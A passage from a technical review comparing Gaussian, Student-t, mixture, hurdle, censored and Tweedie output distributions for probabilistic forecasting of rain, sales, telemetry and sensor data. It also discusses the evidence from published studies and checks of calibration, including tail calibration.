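| Power plant | 8 × 16 | 7.19 | 2.21 | 10.69 | 3.11 |
| Demand | 1 × 32 | 1,973 | 1,686 | 2,691 | 2,249 |
| Demand | 4 × 32 | 3,076 | 3,036 | 4,429 | 4,144 |
| Demand | 4 × 4 | 3,816 | 3,844 | 5,410 | 5,272 |

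On the power-plant data, six of the nine network shapes trained well with both the Gaussian and Student-t likelihoods, and for these the Student-t's CRPS was 0.6 to 1.6% lower. For two other shapes, including 8 × 16, it was 42% and 69% lower because most of the Gaussian networks failed to train. Averaging over all nine shapes makes the Student-t look far better than it would be in practice, because an engineer would not deploy the failed networks.

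The electricity results are more favourable to the Student-t. With a single hidden layer, its CRPS was 8 to 16% lower, and two of these three networks, 1 × 16 and 1 × 32, were the most accurate of all nine. The absolute error fell even more, by 12 to 19%, so the improvement came mainly from better point forecasts. With a Gaussian loss, holidays and other days of unusual demand may distort the fit for ordinary days, though Hsia and colleagues did not test this.

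The summary table also wrongly lists the Student-t as having the better CRPS for the 4 × 4 demand networks and the 8 × 4 power-plant networks. In the full results, the Gaussian has a slightly lower CRPS in both cases. These networks hardly learned anything, so the corrections don't change much.

### Toto's mixture of Student-t distributions

Server telemetry contains more extreme outliers than electricity demand. Toto, Cohen and colleagues' forecasting model, has 151 million parameters and was trained on about 2.4 trillion readings, 43% of them from Datadog's own systems. Earlier forecasting networks, such as Lag-Llama and common implementations of DeepAR, used a single Student-t distribution. Toto's output head instead predicts a weighted mixture of 24 Student-t distributions for each reading. Each component has a location, a scale, a ν above 2 and a weight, so the head outputs 96 numbers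 per reading.

Toto's input scaling helps explain why a mixture of Gaussians was numerically unstable. Toto divides each reading by a running standard deviation of past readings, which cannot fall below √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Suppose a counter stays at zero for hours and then jumps to 10,000. After scaling, the jump is about 31,600. For a component with σ = 1, the Gaussian loss for this reading is about 500 million, and the Student-t loss with ν = 4 is about 48. A single burst could therefore dominate a whole training batch under the Gaussian loss.

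Cohen and colleagues also added a second loss. With ŷ as the mean of the mixture, the full loss is

0.57 × (negative log-likelihood) + 0.43 × log(1 + ½((y − ŷ)/0.1)²).

The second term, the Cauchy loss, is the negative log-likelihood of a Student-t with ν = 1 and a scale of 0.14, apart from a constant. It penalises a point forecast that misses, but hardly increases for extreme outliers. The combined loss isn't a proper scoring rule. When a sensor has rare upward spikes, the Cauchy term is lowest for a forecast whose mean is near the typical reading and so below the true mean, which is a drawback for forecasting totals.

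### What Toto's ablation measures

An ablation study removes one part of a model at a time and measures how much worse the model becomes. Cohen and colleagues trained each version for 75,000 steps and compared the negative log-likelihood on held-out telemetry:

| Change to the model | Increase in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| One scaling factor for the whole series instead of the running one | 27.3% |
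| A single Student-t instead of the mixture | 27.2% |
| No Cauchy loss | 11.1% |
| No attention between channels | 1.6% |

The mixture clearly helps, plausibly because a single Student-t is symmetric and has one peak, while telemetry is skewed and often switches between levels. But the ablation does not compare the Student-t with a Gaussian, because there was no stable Gaussian version to test. Cohen and colleagues also tuned the training settings for mixtures of 8 to 32 components, which may have disadvantaged the single Student-t.

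The percentages are hard to interpret because log scores based on densities shift with the units. If the full model scores 1.0 and the single Student-t 1.27, the increase is 27%. In units ten times smaller, both scores would be 2.30 higher, and the same gap would be an increase of about 8%. The ranking of the versions is meaningful, but a 27% higher score does not mean the forecasts are 27% worse.

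The result for the Cauchy loss is the clearest evidence that steadier training matters. The model trained only on the negative log-likelihood had a worse negative log-likelihood on new data than the model trained with an extra loss term. Because the negative log-likelihood was already the score, the extra term must have helped the optimiser find a better solution or kept the model from overfitting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it keeps components of the mixture from collapsing onto a few readings. Any such effect must be indirect, because the term depends on the mean of the mixture and not on the width of any component.

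### Toto's lead over Moirai

On the BOOM benchmark, Toto has a CRPS of 0.375 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, 12.4% lower than the 0.428 of the second-best model, Moirai. This does not show that Toto's head is better than a Gaussian, because Moirai's head is also a mixture, with Student-t, Gaussian, log-normal and negative binomial components.

The two models also differ in many other ways. Toto was trained on 6.5 times as many distinct readings, and much of its training data comes from the same company's monitoring platform as the benchmark, although from separate systems. Toto also scales its inputs differently, and in the ablation this mattered as much as the mixture.

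Toto's output head is probably not the main reason for its lead over Moirai in CRPS. Toto's absolute error, relative to the naive forecast, is 13.1% lower than Moirai's, which is slightly more than its lead in CRPS. If the advantage came from the shape of Toto's predictive distributions, its lead in CRPS should be larger than its lead in absolute error. The lead in CRPS is also similar across types of metric, from 9% for summary statistics such as percentiles to 14% for gauges such as memory use.

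The results are less clear on general-purpose data. In GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that covers energy, traffic, retail and other fields, Toto ranked second with a CRPS of 0.437, behind TEMPO, which was trained on the target data and scored 0.434. Measuring the effect of the output head would require training Toto with Moirai's mixture, or Moirai with Toto's, on the same data.

### Financial returns as an analogy

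*Heads, Not Backbones* isolates the effect of the output head, but it uses financial data, and none of its neural networks has a Student-t output. The results are still relevant because returns, like sensor readings, have heavy tails. The main data are monthly returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2023. The experiment combined four backbones with three heads: a point forecast, a Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians. Each combination was trained on five successive periods and from three random starts.

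The study scores the point forecast by adding Gaussian noise of a fixed width, so comparing the point head with the Gaussian head mainly measures the benefit of letting the width change over time. Switching from the point head to the Gaussian head improved the CRPS by about 1.3%, and switching from the Gaussian to the mixture improved it by another 2.4%. A statistical test found no difference in squared error between any of the 12 combinations, so, unlike in the Bayesian networks, the gain came from the distribution and not from the point forecast.

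The same experiment on other series gave mixed results. The table shows the average improvement in CRPS over a fixed reference model, the TimesNet backbone with a point head, so negative values are worse than the reference.

| Head | Monthly S&P 500 | Daily S&P 500 | VIX | Treasury yield | Euro/dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian | +1.2% | +0.5% | −24.4% | −4.7% | −7.0% |
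| Mixture | +3.6% | +1.0% | +3.8% | −0.6% | −0.1% |

The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, is the closest of these to sensor data, because it stays low for long periods and then spikes. On the VIX, the Gaussian head is 24% worse than the reference, while the mixture is 4% better. This is probably because the spikes make the Gaussian too wide for ordinary days, as in the earlier example with 1% spikes, where the wide Gaussian lost 16%. On Treasury yields and the euro/dollar exchange rate, neither density head beats the reference. The mixture's gain also varies over time. At a one-month horizon, the mixture was 5% worse than the Gaussian during the 2008 financial crisis, although it should be most useful in a crisis.

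The mixture of Gaussians trained without trouble here but was unstable in Toto's case. Monthly share returns rarely exceed a few standard deviations, so they never produce losses in the hundreds of millions. However, the mixture's pinball loss for the 1% quantile was 7% higher than the point head's, because even a mixture of Gaussians has thin tails far from the centre. A mixture of Student-t distributions might do better there.

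This study's closest thing to a direct test of the Student-t uses GARCH, a classical model that predicts the next variance from recent squared errors. At a one-month horizon, GARCH's CRPS was 0.75% worse than the reference with Gaussian noise and 0.34% better with skewed Student-t noise. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is close to the theoretical 0.9% for a Student-t with ν = 4. But in other GARCH results from the same study, a Gaussian version was at least 6.8% better than the reference, so this agreement may be partly luck.

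### Narrower intervals at the same coverage

Pourkamali-Anaraki compared networks with Student-t outputs against Gaussian networks, quantile regression and Monte Carlo dropout, which produces a spread of forecasts by randomly switching off units. The comparison used the width and coverage of 90% prediction intervals rather than the CRPS. With the same architecture, the Student-t networks consistently gave narrower intervals than the Gaussian networks and still had adequate coverage.

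The first data set in the study shows where the difference comes from. It has 1,000 training samples of a straight line with Gaussian noise that grows with the input, and 10% of the samples get additional noise with three times the standard deviation. In units of the local noise level, the total variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the best Gaussian has σ = 1.38. The following table compares its 90% interval with those of the best Student-t with ν = 4 and the true distribution.

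| Forecast | 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ±2.27 | 93% |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | ±2.04 | 91% |
| True distribution | ±1.95 | 90% |

The Student-t interval is 10% narrower than the Gaussian interval, and its coverage is closer to 90%. The average CRPS improves little, because the Gaussian's is only 1.0% worse than the true distribution's. The 10% would still matter to an operator who sets alarm limits from the intervals, so the choice of distribution can be important even when the gain in CRPS is small.

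### The power-module study

Scarpa and colleagues report a large reduction in error for a model with a Student-t head, but the reduction has other causes. Their networks estimate how much of a power module's life has been used up. The baseline networks received only the current and the relative change in voltage. The improved networks also received measures of accumulated damage, and their loss penalized estimates that fell as damage increased.

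One of the damage measures comes from Miner's rule, which adds up the fraction of a module's life that each heating cycle uses. By the formula Scarpa and colleagues fitted to their data, a cycle with a temperature swing of 100 °C and 1.5 seconds of heating uses about 1/434,000 of the module's life. The sum should reach 1 at failure, and for the 24 modules it averaged 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so the rule is close on average but often far off for a single module.

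Scarpa and colleagues divided the modules into four groups and tested on each group after training on the other three. The added inputs and the penalty together reduced the absolute error by up to 60% according to the introduction, and by about 70% according to the abstract. Both figures come from comparing models that differ in inputs and loss, so neither measures the benefit of the Student-t output. A test of that benefit would keep the inputs and the penalty fixed, train once with a Gaussian output and once with a Student-t, and compare the results separately for modules with and without broken bond wires.

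## What have experiments found for hurdle and other zero-aware outputs?

Outputs that give zero its own probability clearly beat a Gaussian when many readings are zero. The differences among hurdle, censored and Tweedie outputs are much smaller and appear mainly at extreme quantiles. The best of the three depends on the data and the network. Most of the evidence comes from rain and sales data, and much of it is point-forecast errors, which don't measure whether a forecast gives zero the right probability.

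### Rain gauges in the Alps

Schlosser, Hothorn and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain*, forecast daily rain totals in July at 95 gauges in and around Tyrol, Austria. Each gauge had 744 July days for training (1985 to 2008) and 124 for testing (2009 to 2012). The inputs were 80 quantities from weather-model forecasts, such as the predicted rain total and the air pressure.

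All the main models output a censored Gaussian and differ only in how they compute its μ and σ. The simplest is a linear regression on the weather model's rain forecast. The most flexible is a forest of 100 decision trees, which finds past days with similar weather and fits the censored Gaussian to them. At Axams, a typical gauge, the forest improved the CRPS by about 5.5% over the regression, and two models that use smooth curves improved it by about 4%.

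To isolate the effect of the output distribution, Schlosser and colleagues then refitted all the models at 15 gauges with a hurdle output that uses a truncated Gaussian for the amount. The results hardly changed. The hurdle gave small improvements at some gauges, but its scores varied more from gauge to gauge. A censored logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, also made little difference.

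The censored Gaussian did so well partly because of the data. A weather model that predicts a lot of rain also makes a dry day unlikely, so tying the chance of rain to the amount does little harm. The hurdle has more parameters to estimate, and it can fit the amounts only to the wet days among the 744. July is also the wettest month in Tyrol, so a desert gauge would be a harder test for the censored model. None of the models had a plain Gaussian output, so the study doesn't measure how much a forecaster gains by modelling the zeros.

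### Hourly rain at weather stations

Donner and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Their Observation Assimilation Transformer (OAT) uses a weather model and readings from nearby stations to estimate the current weather at places without a station. It outputs the same kind of predictive distribution as a forecasting model, though it does not forecast.

For rain, OAT outputs a hurdle distribution with a log-normal G. A competing transformer that works on a fixed grid and a small network that uses only weather-model and terrain data do the same. Two Gaussian-process models, which treat the values at all stations as jointly Gaussian, instead fit a Gaussian to log(y + 0.001), where y is the rain in millimetres. For temperature, every model outputs a Gaussian. The table shows the CRPS at stations held out of training, in a later year than the training data.

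| Model | Output for rain | Rain, Switzerland (mm) | Rain, Europe (mm) | Temperature, Switzerland (°C) | Temperature, Europe (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Hurdle | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.786 | 0.903 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian on log scale | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.815 | 0.934 |
| Deep-kernel Gaussian process | Gaussian on log scale | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| Grid transformer | Hurdle | 0.073 | 0.060 | 1.115 | 0.882 |
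| OAT | Hurdle | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.751 | 0.714 |

The Gaussian processes use readings from nearby stations, which the small network does not have. On temperature, where all the outputs are Gaussian, their CRPS ranges from 5% worse than the small network's to 3% better. On rain, it is 9 to 21% worse. In Switzerland, the deep-kernel version had a worse CRPS for rain than the small network despite a slightly lower absolute error (0.119 mm compared with 0.122 mm). Its Gaussian on the log scale is probably the reason, although the models also differ in other ways.

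That output fits data with many dry hours badly. Suppose 90% of hours are dry and the rest have 1 mm of rain. On the log scale, the dry hours lie at −6.9 and the wet hours at 0, so a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has μ = −6.2 and σ = 2.1. It gives more than 0.1 mm of rain a probability of 2.9% instead of 10%, and its expected rainfall is 0.016 mm instead of 0.1 mm. Donner and colleagues train with the CRPS, which would give somewhat different parameters, but no Gaussian can have separate peaks for dry and wet hours.

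Better input information improved rain forecasts more than a better output distribution did. With the same hurdle distribution, OAT's rain CRPS was 31% lower than the small network's in Switzerland and 20% lower in Europe, mostly because OAT's input includes whether it is raining at the neighbouring stations.

### A Tweedie output for South Australian rain

Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Deep Extreme Transformer*, add a Tweedie output to a transformer that forecasts daily rain. Their data cover 1948 to 2014, and 80% of the values are zero. The data come from a reanalysis, a weather model's reconstruction of past weather, rather than from gauges. The grid spacing is 2.5 degrees, so each value describes an area more than 200 km across.

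The network forecasts the next 24 to 720 days from 96 days of input. For 96-day forecasts, its squared error was 0.532, compared with 0.678 for the best competing network. When Gao and colleagues replaced the Tweedie output with an ordinary regression output, the error rose by 19% to 0.635. Every other change they tested raised the error more, so the output was not the most important part of the model.

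This experiment isolates the effect of the output distribution, but only on point forecasts, because Gao and colleagues report squared and absolute errors and no CRPS. Their forecast distributions are also unlikely to be right, because the published loss can teach the network a sensible mean but not a sensible dispersion φ. The loss divides a non-negative penalty for the forecast error by φ and omits the term that normalises the density, so a larger φ always lowers it. As φ grows, the Tweedie probability of zero approaches 1, whatever the data.

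The loss also gives dry days a quarter of the weight of wet days. If 80% of days are dry, they make up 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 50% of the total weight, so the share of wet days rises from 20% to 50%. On days that the network can't tell apart, the best mean under this loss is therefore 2.5 times the true mean. That should raise the squared error, which is hard to reconcile with the full model having the lowest error in the study.

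The long horizons are another reason for caution, because the scores there mostly measure how well a network has learned the seasonal average. Nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day a year ahead, and the squared error rises only from 0.512 over 24 days to 0.580 over 720 days.

### Three outputs on sales and spare parts

The best-controlled comparison of outputs uses sales. In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato and colleagues trained several networks on five data sets with more than 40,000 series in total:

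| Data | Series | Length | Average gap between sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, Walmart sales | 30,490 | 1,941 days | 6.2 days |
| UCI, online shop sales | 1,191 | 76 days | 10.1 days |
| Auto, vehicle sales | 3,000 | 18 months | 1.3 months |
| Carparts, car parts sales | 2,493 | 45 months | 5.6 months |
| RAF, aircraft spare parts | 5,000 | 72 months | 9.8 months |

Damato and colleagues built three versions of each network, with a negative binomial, a hurdle (with a shifted negative binomial as G) or a Tweedie output, and trained each version ten times from different random starts. They scored the forecasts with the pinball loss at five quantiles from 50% to 99%, and divided each series' loss by the loss from using the fixed quantiles of its training data as the forecast.

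With TiDE, a simple feed-forward network that was the most accurate model overall, the outputs perform almost equally at the median, where the hurdle and Tweedie losses are within 0.05 of the negative binomial's on every data set. At the 95% quantile, the order depends on the data set. The hurdle's loss is 0.32 lower than the negative binomial's on Auto and 0.21 higher on UCI.

The differences are larger at the 99% quantile. The table shows them relative to the negative binomial for TiDE and for DLinear, an even simpler linear model. Negative values are better.

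| Data | TiDE, hurdle | TiDE, Tweedie | DLinear, hurdle | DLinear, Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| UCI | −0.39 | −0.97 | +0.92 | −0.40 |
| Auto | −0.55 | −0.23 | +0.06 | −0.19 |
| Carparts | −0.01 | −0.24 | +0.05 | −0.31 |
| RAF | −0.05 | −0.23 | +0.03 | −0.19 |

As a baseline, always forecasting the quantiles of the training data gives a loss of 1.24 on M5 and 7.06 on UCI. The Tweedie beats the negative binomial in all ten comparisons. The hurdle beats the negative binomial on every data set with TiDE, but only on M5 with DLinear. On M5, PatchTST, a transformer, did worse with the Tweedie, and a model built from decision trees failed numerically with it.

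These gains would barely affect the CRPS, because it covers all quantile levels and those above 98% are only 2% of the range. They should still matter to a company that keeps enough spare parts for 99% of months.

Part of the Tweedie's advantage may come from scaling rather than from its shape. A network can learn a Tweedie on scaled data and multiply the forecast by the scale. For the negative binomial, a count distribution, Damato and colleagues multiply the mean instead, which changes the shape. If the network outputs a negative binomial with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75 for a series with a scale of 100, multiplying the mean gives a distribution with mean 50 and a 99% quantile of 232. Multiplying the forecast would give the same mean but a 99% quantile of 400. The network can learn to compensate, but the correction it needs depends on the scale of the series.

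### A hurdle against a Gaussian

None of these networks has a Gaussian output, but two of the simpler models in the same study allow a comparison between hurdle and Gaussian outputs. Both learn from one series at a time. iETS is a hurdle model with a gamma distribution for the positive values, and the Markov Walk outputs a Gaussian. Their mean forecasts are about equally accurate, with scaled errors of 0.62 and 0.61 on the RAF data and 1.34 for both on the UCI data. Differences in their quantile losses should therefore come mainly from the shape of the distribution.

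| Quantile | RAF, hurdle | RAF, Gaussian | UCI, hurdle | UCI, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 3.10 | 3.51 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 1.15 | 3.23 | 3.31 |
| 95% | 1.29 | 1.31 | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| 99% | 2.61 | 3.36 | 7.18 | 8.02 |

On RAF, the Gaussian is about 25% worse than the hurdle at the median and 29% worse at the 99% quantile, but the two are nearly tied at 95%. An example with 90% zeros and other readings that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 shows why. The true 80%, 95% and 99% quantiles are 0, 0.69 and 2.30, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.47, 0.82 and 1.11. The Gaussian's quantiles are too high over most of the range and far too low at the top, so they must cross the true ones in between. Evaluating only the 95% quantile could therefore miss these errors.

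Fixed quantiles of the past data did about as well as the hurdle on these two data sets, and did better at the 99% quantile on RAF, with a loss of 2.12. When a part sells about once in ten months, a model can learn little more than these quantiles from the past few years of data.

### From sales to sensors

The Gaussian's failure on sales data should carry over to sensors because it comes from the high share of zeros. An event counter with 90% zeros will show the same pattern.

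The ranking of the zero-aware outputs is less likely to carry over to sensor data. Sales are small whole numbers, whereas rain, flow and power are continuous, so a negative binomial doesn't apply to them and the scaling problem disappears. Sensor series are also much longer, which makes it easier to fit a hurdle's extra parameters. At one reading a minute, a sensor matches the longest series in the study in about 32 hours. Sensor zeros often come in long runs, so recent readings predict them far better than last week's sales predict whether a spare part will sell today. This gives a hurdle's classifier more information, and a Tweedie, which ties the probability of a zero to the amounts, could do relatively worse.

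Many sensors also report in parallel, and their zeros tend to coincide. *Deep Hurdle Networks for Zero-Inflated Multi-Target Regression* (Kong, Bai and colleagues, 2020) applies a hurdle network to a similar problem in ecology, estimating the abundance of 100 species at once. Only 8.5% of the fish-catch values and 19.8% of the bird counts are nonzero. The network gives each species a hidden normal variable and treats the species as present when that variable is positive. These variables are correlated, so species that live together tend to appear together in the estimates.

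The same idea would also work for neighbouring rain gauges. If two gauges each have a 30% chance of rain and the forecasts are independent, the probability that both are wet is 9%. With a correlation of 0.9 between the hidden variables, it is 24%, which matters for a flood forecast. OAT does not model this dependence, so its forecasts for separate stations do not combine into a realistic rain field. Kong and colleagues report more accurate estimates than earlier methods for many outputs, but they measure accuracy with correlations and squared errors, which don't test whether the joint probabilities are right.

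### Errors that reward forecasting zero

*Switch-Hurdle*, a hurdle network for retail demand, is also evaluated on point-forecast errors. On the M5 data it had the lowest weighted squared error, 0.631 compared with 0.640 for the next-best network, but its plain squared error was slightly worse than that of two competitors. Its ablations change the encoder but not the output, so they don't show what the hurdle contributes.

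On a sample of data from the retailer eMAG, the study reports total absolute error as a percentage of total sales, so forecasting zero for every product on every day scores 100%. Several methods did worse, including a seasonal statistical model (102%) and PatchTST trained on a likelihood (121%). *Switch-Hurdle* scored 74.7% when trained on its hurdle likelihood and 57.0% when trained mainly on absolute error. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so training on it pulls the forecast towards the median, which is zero for slow-selling products. The lower score therefore doesn't mean the second version has a better predictive distribution.

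Wearable data has the same problem. In OpenMHC, Schuetz and colleagues test how well models forecast hourly steps, heart rate, sleep and workouts over the next 24 hours. They score continuous channels by absolute error and yes/no channels by how well the forecasts rank the hours. The table shows the average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | All channels | Activity channels |
|---|---|---|
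| AutoARIMA, a classical statistical model | 5.9% | −1.8% |
| Toto | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| Toto, trained further on OpenMHC | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| DLinear, trained only on OpenMHC | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| Chronos-2, a large pretrained model | 36.4% | 30.5% |

Chronos-2 had the best overall score, 37.6%, after further training. These figures show which models produce good point forecasts, but they don't show much about how well the models predict zeros. Suppose 60% of a wearer's evening hours have no steps, and the steps in the other hours follow an exponential distribution with mean 500. Forecasting the correct mean of 200 steps gives an average absolute error of 268, while forecasting zero gives 200. A hurdle model with the correct π of 0.4 and one with a π of 0.01 both have a median of zero, so they get the same score if they forecast their medians. Under the CRPS, the correct forecast scores 160 and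 the one with π = 0.01 scores about 198, almost as bad as a certain forecast of zero.

The effect is large in another OpenMHC task, in which models fill gaps in minute-by-minute data. Filling every gap with the channel's most common value cut the absolute error on the activity channels by 46.5% compared with repeating the last reading. LSM-2, the best neural network for single-day data, cut it by 40.0%. Filling the gaps with the channel's mean was 36.3% worse than repeating the last reading. Schuetz and colleagues attribute the constant value's success to the many zeros in some activity channels.

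The ranking score for the yes/no channels has a similar limitation. If a model halves every workout probability, the hours stay in the same order and the score doesn't change. Toto already outputs a full distribution for each reading, so computing its CRPS on the step counts would need no new training.

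## What do these distributions do to calibration?

A Gaussian fitted to heavy-tailed readings gives 50% intervals that are too wide and 99% intervals that are too narrow. A Student-t with the right ν corrects both, but one with the wrong ν, or one fitted to skewed readings, is also miscalibrated. Hurdle models are harder to check because interval coverage is not very informative when most readings are zero.

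### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas coverage tests one interval at a time. The PIT of a reading y is F(y), the forecast probability of a reading no higher than y. In the cold store, a Gaussian forecast with mean 4.0 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C gives the reading of 4.6 °C a PIT of 0.88. If the forecasts are correct and continuous, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bar of a ten-bar histogram holds about 10% of them. The coverage of the central 90% interval is the share of PITs between 0.05 and 0.95.

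Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle of the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram, because too few readings fall in the tails of the forecast distribution. Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U shape, and biased forecasts produce a slope.

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated 10,000 readings, each with a new mean and a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who always issues the overall distribution gets a flat histogram, but the 90% intervals are 4.65 wide, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who knows each mean. Another forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picks one of three faulty forecasts at random each time: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or 30% too wide. This histogram is also almost flat, and the 90% intervals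 cover 89.5% of readings. The two biased forecasts each cover 86% and the wide one covers 97%, so the errors cancel in the average.

Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the narrowest of the calibrated forecasts. They also use proper scores, which reflect both calibration and sharpness. The CRPS was 0.56 for the correct forecasts, 0.61 for the mixture of faulty ones and 0.78 for the forecaster who ignored the mean.

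### A Gaussian on heavy-tailed readings

Suppose again that the readings come from a Student-t with ν = 4 and σ = 1. The table compares the central intervals of two forecasts, this Student-t and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The Student-t intervals have exactly their nominal coverage because the Student-t is the true distribution.

| Promised coverage | Gaussian interval | Gaussian's actual coverage | Student-t interval |
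|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.95 | 60.6% | ±0.74 |
| 90% | ±2.33 | 91.9% | ±2.13 |
| 95% | ±2.77 | 95.0% | ±2.78 |
| 99% | ±3.64 | 97.8% | ±4.60 |
| 99.9% | ±4.65 | 99.0% | ±8.61 |

The Gaussian's 95% interval has almost exactly the right coverage, so checking only that level won't reveal the problem. Its 99.9% interval misses ten times as many readings as it should. A sensor that reports once a minute and triggers an alarm outside the 99.9% interval will produce about 14 false alarms a day instead of 1.4.

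The usual PIT histogram does not reveal the narrow tails either. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. With 10 bars, the heights in this example fall from 13.1% in the middle to 7.2% at the ends, a hump that suggests the Gaussian is too wide everywhere. With 20 bars, each end bar holds 4.0% of the readings instead of the 5% expected under calibration. The excess of extreme readings appears only with much finer bars, where the top 0.5% of the PIT range holds 1.1% of the readings.

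A plot on the normal scale shows the tails better, according to *graphical evaluation methodology*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package topmodels. The plot converts each PIT to the matching quantile of a standard normal and compares the sorted values with those of a normal sample. In the example, a reading of 10 becomes 7.1 under the Gaussian forecast and 3.5 under the Student-t. A value of 7.1 would be extraordinary even among millions of draws from a standard normal.

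Wind data from a site on the border of Oregon and Washington show the pattern in the first rows of the table. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 forecasts of the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead. The 50% intervals of a standard time-series model with a Gaussian output contained 55.6% of the observations, its 90% intervals contained 90.4%, and its PIT histogram had a hump. The hump came mainly from calm and turbulent spells that the model's width did not follow, rather than from heavy tails. A second model, which distinguishes wind regimes and uses readings from two other towers, had coverage of 51.2% and 88.4%, and its 90% intervals were 19% narrower. A hump is therefore a reason to improve σ before changing the distribution family.

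In the earlier example, 1% of readings were at ±20 and the Gaussian's 90% interval covered 99% of readings. The 50%, 90% and 99% intervals of the fitted Student-t with ν = 4 cover 47%, 92% and 99%. Its 99.9% interval also covers only 99.0%, because it ends at ±7.4 and every spike lies outside it.

### A predictive check on real data

A predictive check simulates whole data sets from a fitted model and tests whether a feature of the real data is typical of them. Frazier and Wang (*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, 2026) applied one to the immune-cell counts of 2,139 HIV patients in a clinical trial. They fitted one regression with Gaussian noise and another with Student-t noise, then simulated 100 data sets from each. Both models reproduced a measure of overall spread, but only the Student-t model reproduced the 99.5% quantile of the absolute residuals. The Gaussian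 model's p-value for that quantile was below 0.0001.

The result agrees with the table above, but the p-value overstates its precision. With 100 simulations, the smallest nonzero p-value the method can produce is 0.02, so the reported value means the real quantile lay beyond all 100 simulated ones. About 11 patients determine that quantile. The Gaussian's success on overall spread is weak evidence for it, because a Gaussian fit sets its variance to match the data.

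### When the Student-t is miscalibrated

If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting Student-t with ν fixed at 4 has a scale of 0.83. Its 50% interval covers 46% of readings and its 90% interval covers 92%, differences that few operators would notice. Its 99% interval runs to ±3.83 instead of ±2.58. Only about one reading in 7,700 falls outside that interval instead of one in 100, so an alarm set at these limits will miss moderate faults.

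When readings are skewed, a Student-t interval is too wide on one side and too narrow on the other. The earlier response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 ms. A Student-t with ν = 5, location 149 ms and scale 136 ms has a 90% interval from −125 to 423 ms. No reading falls below this interval, and 12% fall above it instead of 5%. Total coverage is 88%, which is close enough to 90% to look acceptable, so forecasters should count the misses at each end separately.

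Learning one ν for each sensor can also make forecasts miscalibrated if the shape of the noise changes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian at night and a Student-t with ν = 2 during the day, and the model fits the best σ for each period but keeps ν at 4. The 99% interval then misses one reading in 7,700 at night and one in 34 during the day. Average coverage is 98.5%, close to the nominal 99%, although the interval is too wide at night and too narrow during the day. Splitting the PITs by time of day, load or forecast width reveals such errors, and a separate ν for each period would fix this one.

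### Calibration in the tail

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose a check for extremes with two parts. For a high threshold t, the occurrence ratio is the number of readings above t divided by the number that the forecasts predicted. It should be close to 1. The severity check uses only the readings above t and computes

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

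which is the PIT for the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. These values should again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For the Gaussian forecast of Student-t readings, the occurrence ratio is 0.74 at a threshold of 2, 1.18 at 3 and 18 at 5. The severity check also fails, because the Gaussian predicts that 1.2% of readings above 3 will exceed 5, and 19% do.

Both parts are necessary because a forecast can predict the right number of exceedances and be wrong about their size, or describe their size correctly and predict far too few. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration, or the reverse. Scores cannot replace the check either, because Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an average score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues extended the result to sets of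 scores.

They then tested the check on one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecast and reading. Two of their models corrected a weather model's output and differed only in the distribution. One used a censored logistic and the other a censored generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier upper tail. Both passed the ordinary calibration checks. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was far too light, and it failed tests of both occurrence and severity at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm. The extreme-value model was much better calibrated in the tail, though it failed the severity test at 5 mm.

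In the Tyrolean results, replacing a censored Gaussian with a censored logistic hardly changed the scores. Two rain forecasts with nearly the same CRPS may not be equally good for flood warnings.

Checking calibration for extreme values requires many extreme readings. About 0.5% of the rain readings exceeded 15 mm, or about 400 across all the stations but only three or four per station in two years. An operator with one gauge can test a lower threshold or pool its readings with those from other gauges, though pooling may hide differences among the gauges.

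### The PIT when readings can be zero

The PIT needs a change for hurdle forecasts. If F(0) = 1 − π were the PIT of every zero, a correct forecast would produce a tall spike instead of a flat histogram. The randomised PIT avoids this by spreading each zero over the probability that the forecast gave it:

PIT = F(y−) + V (F(y) − F(y−)),

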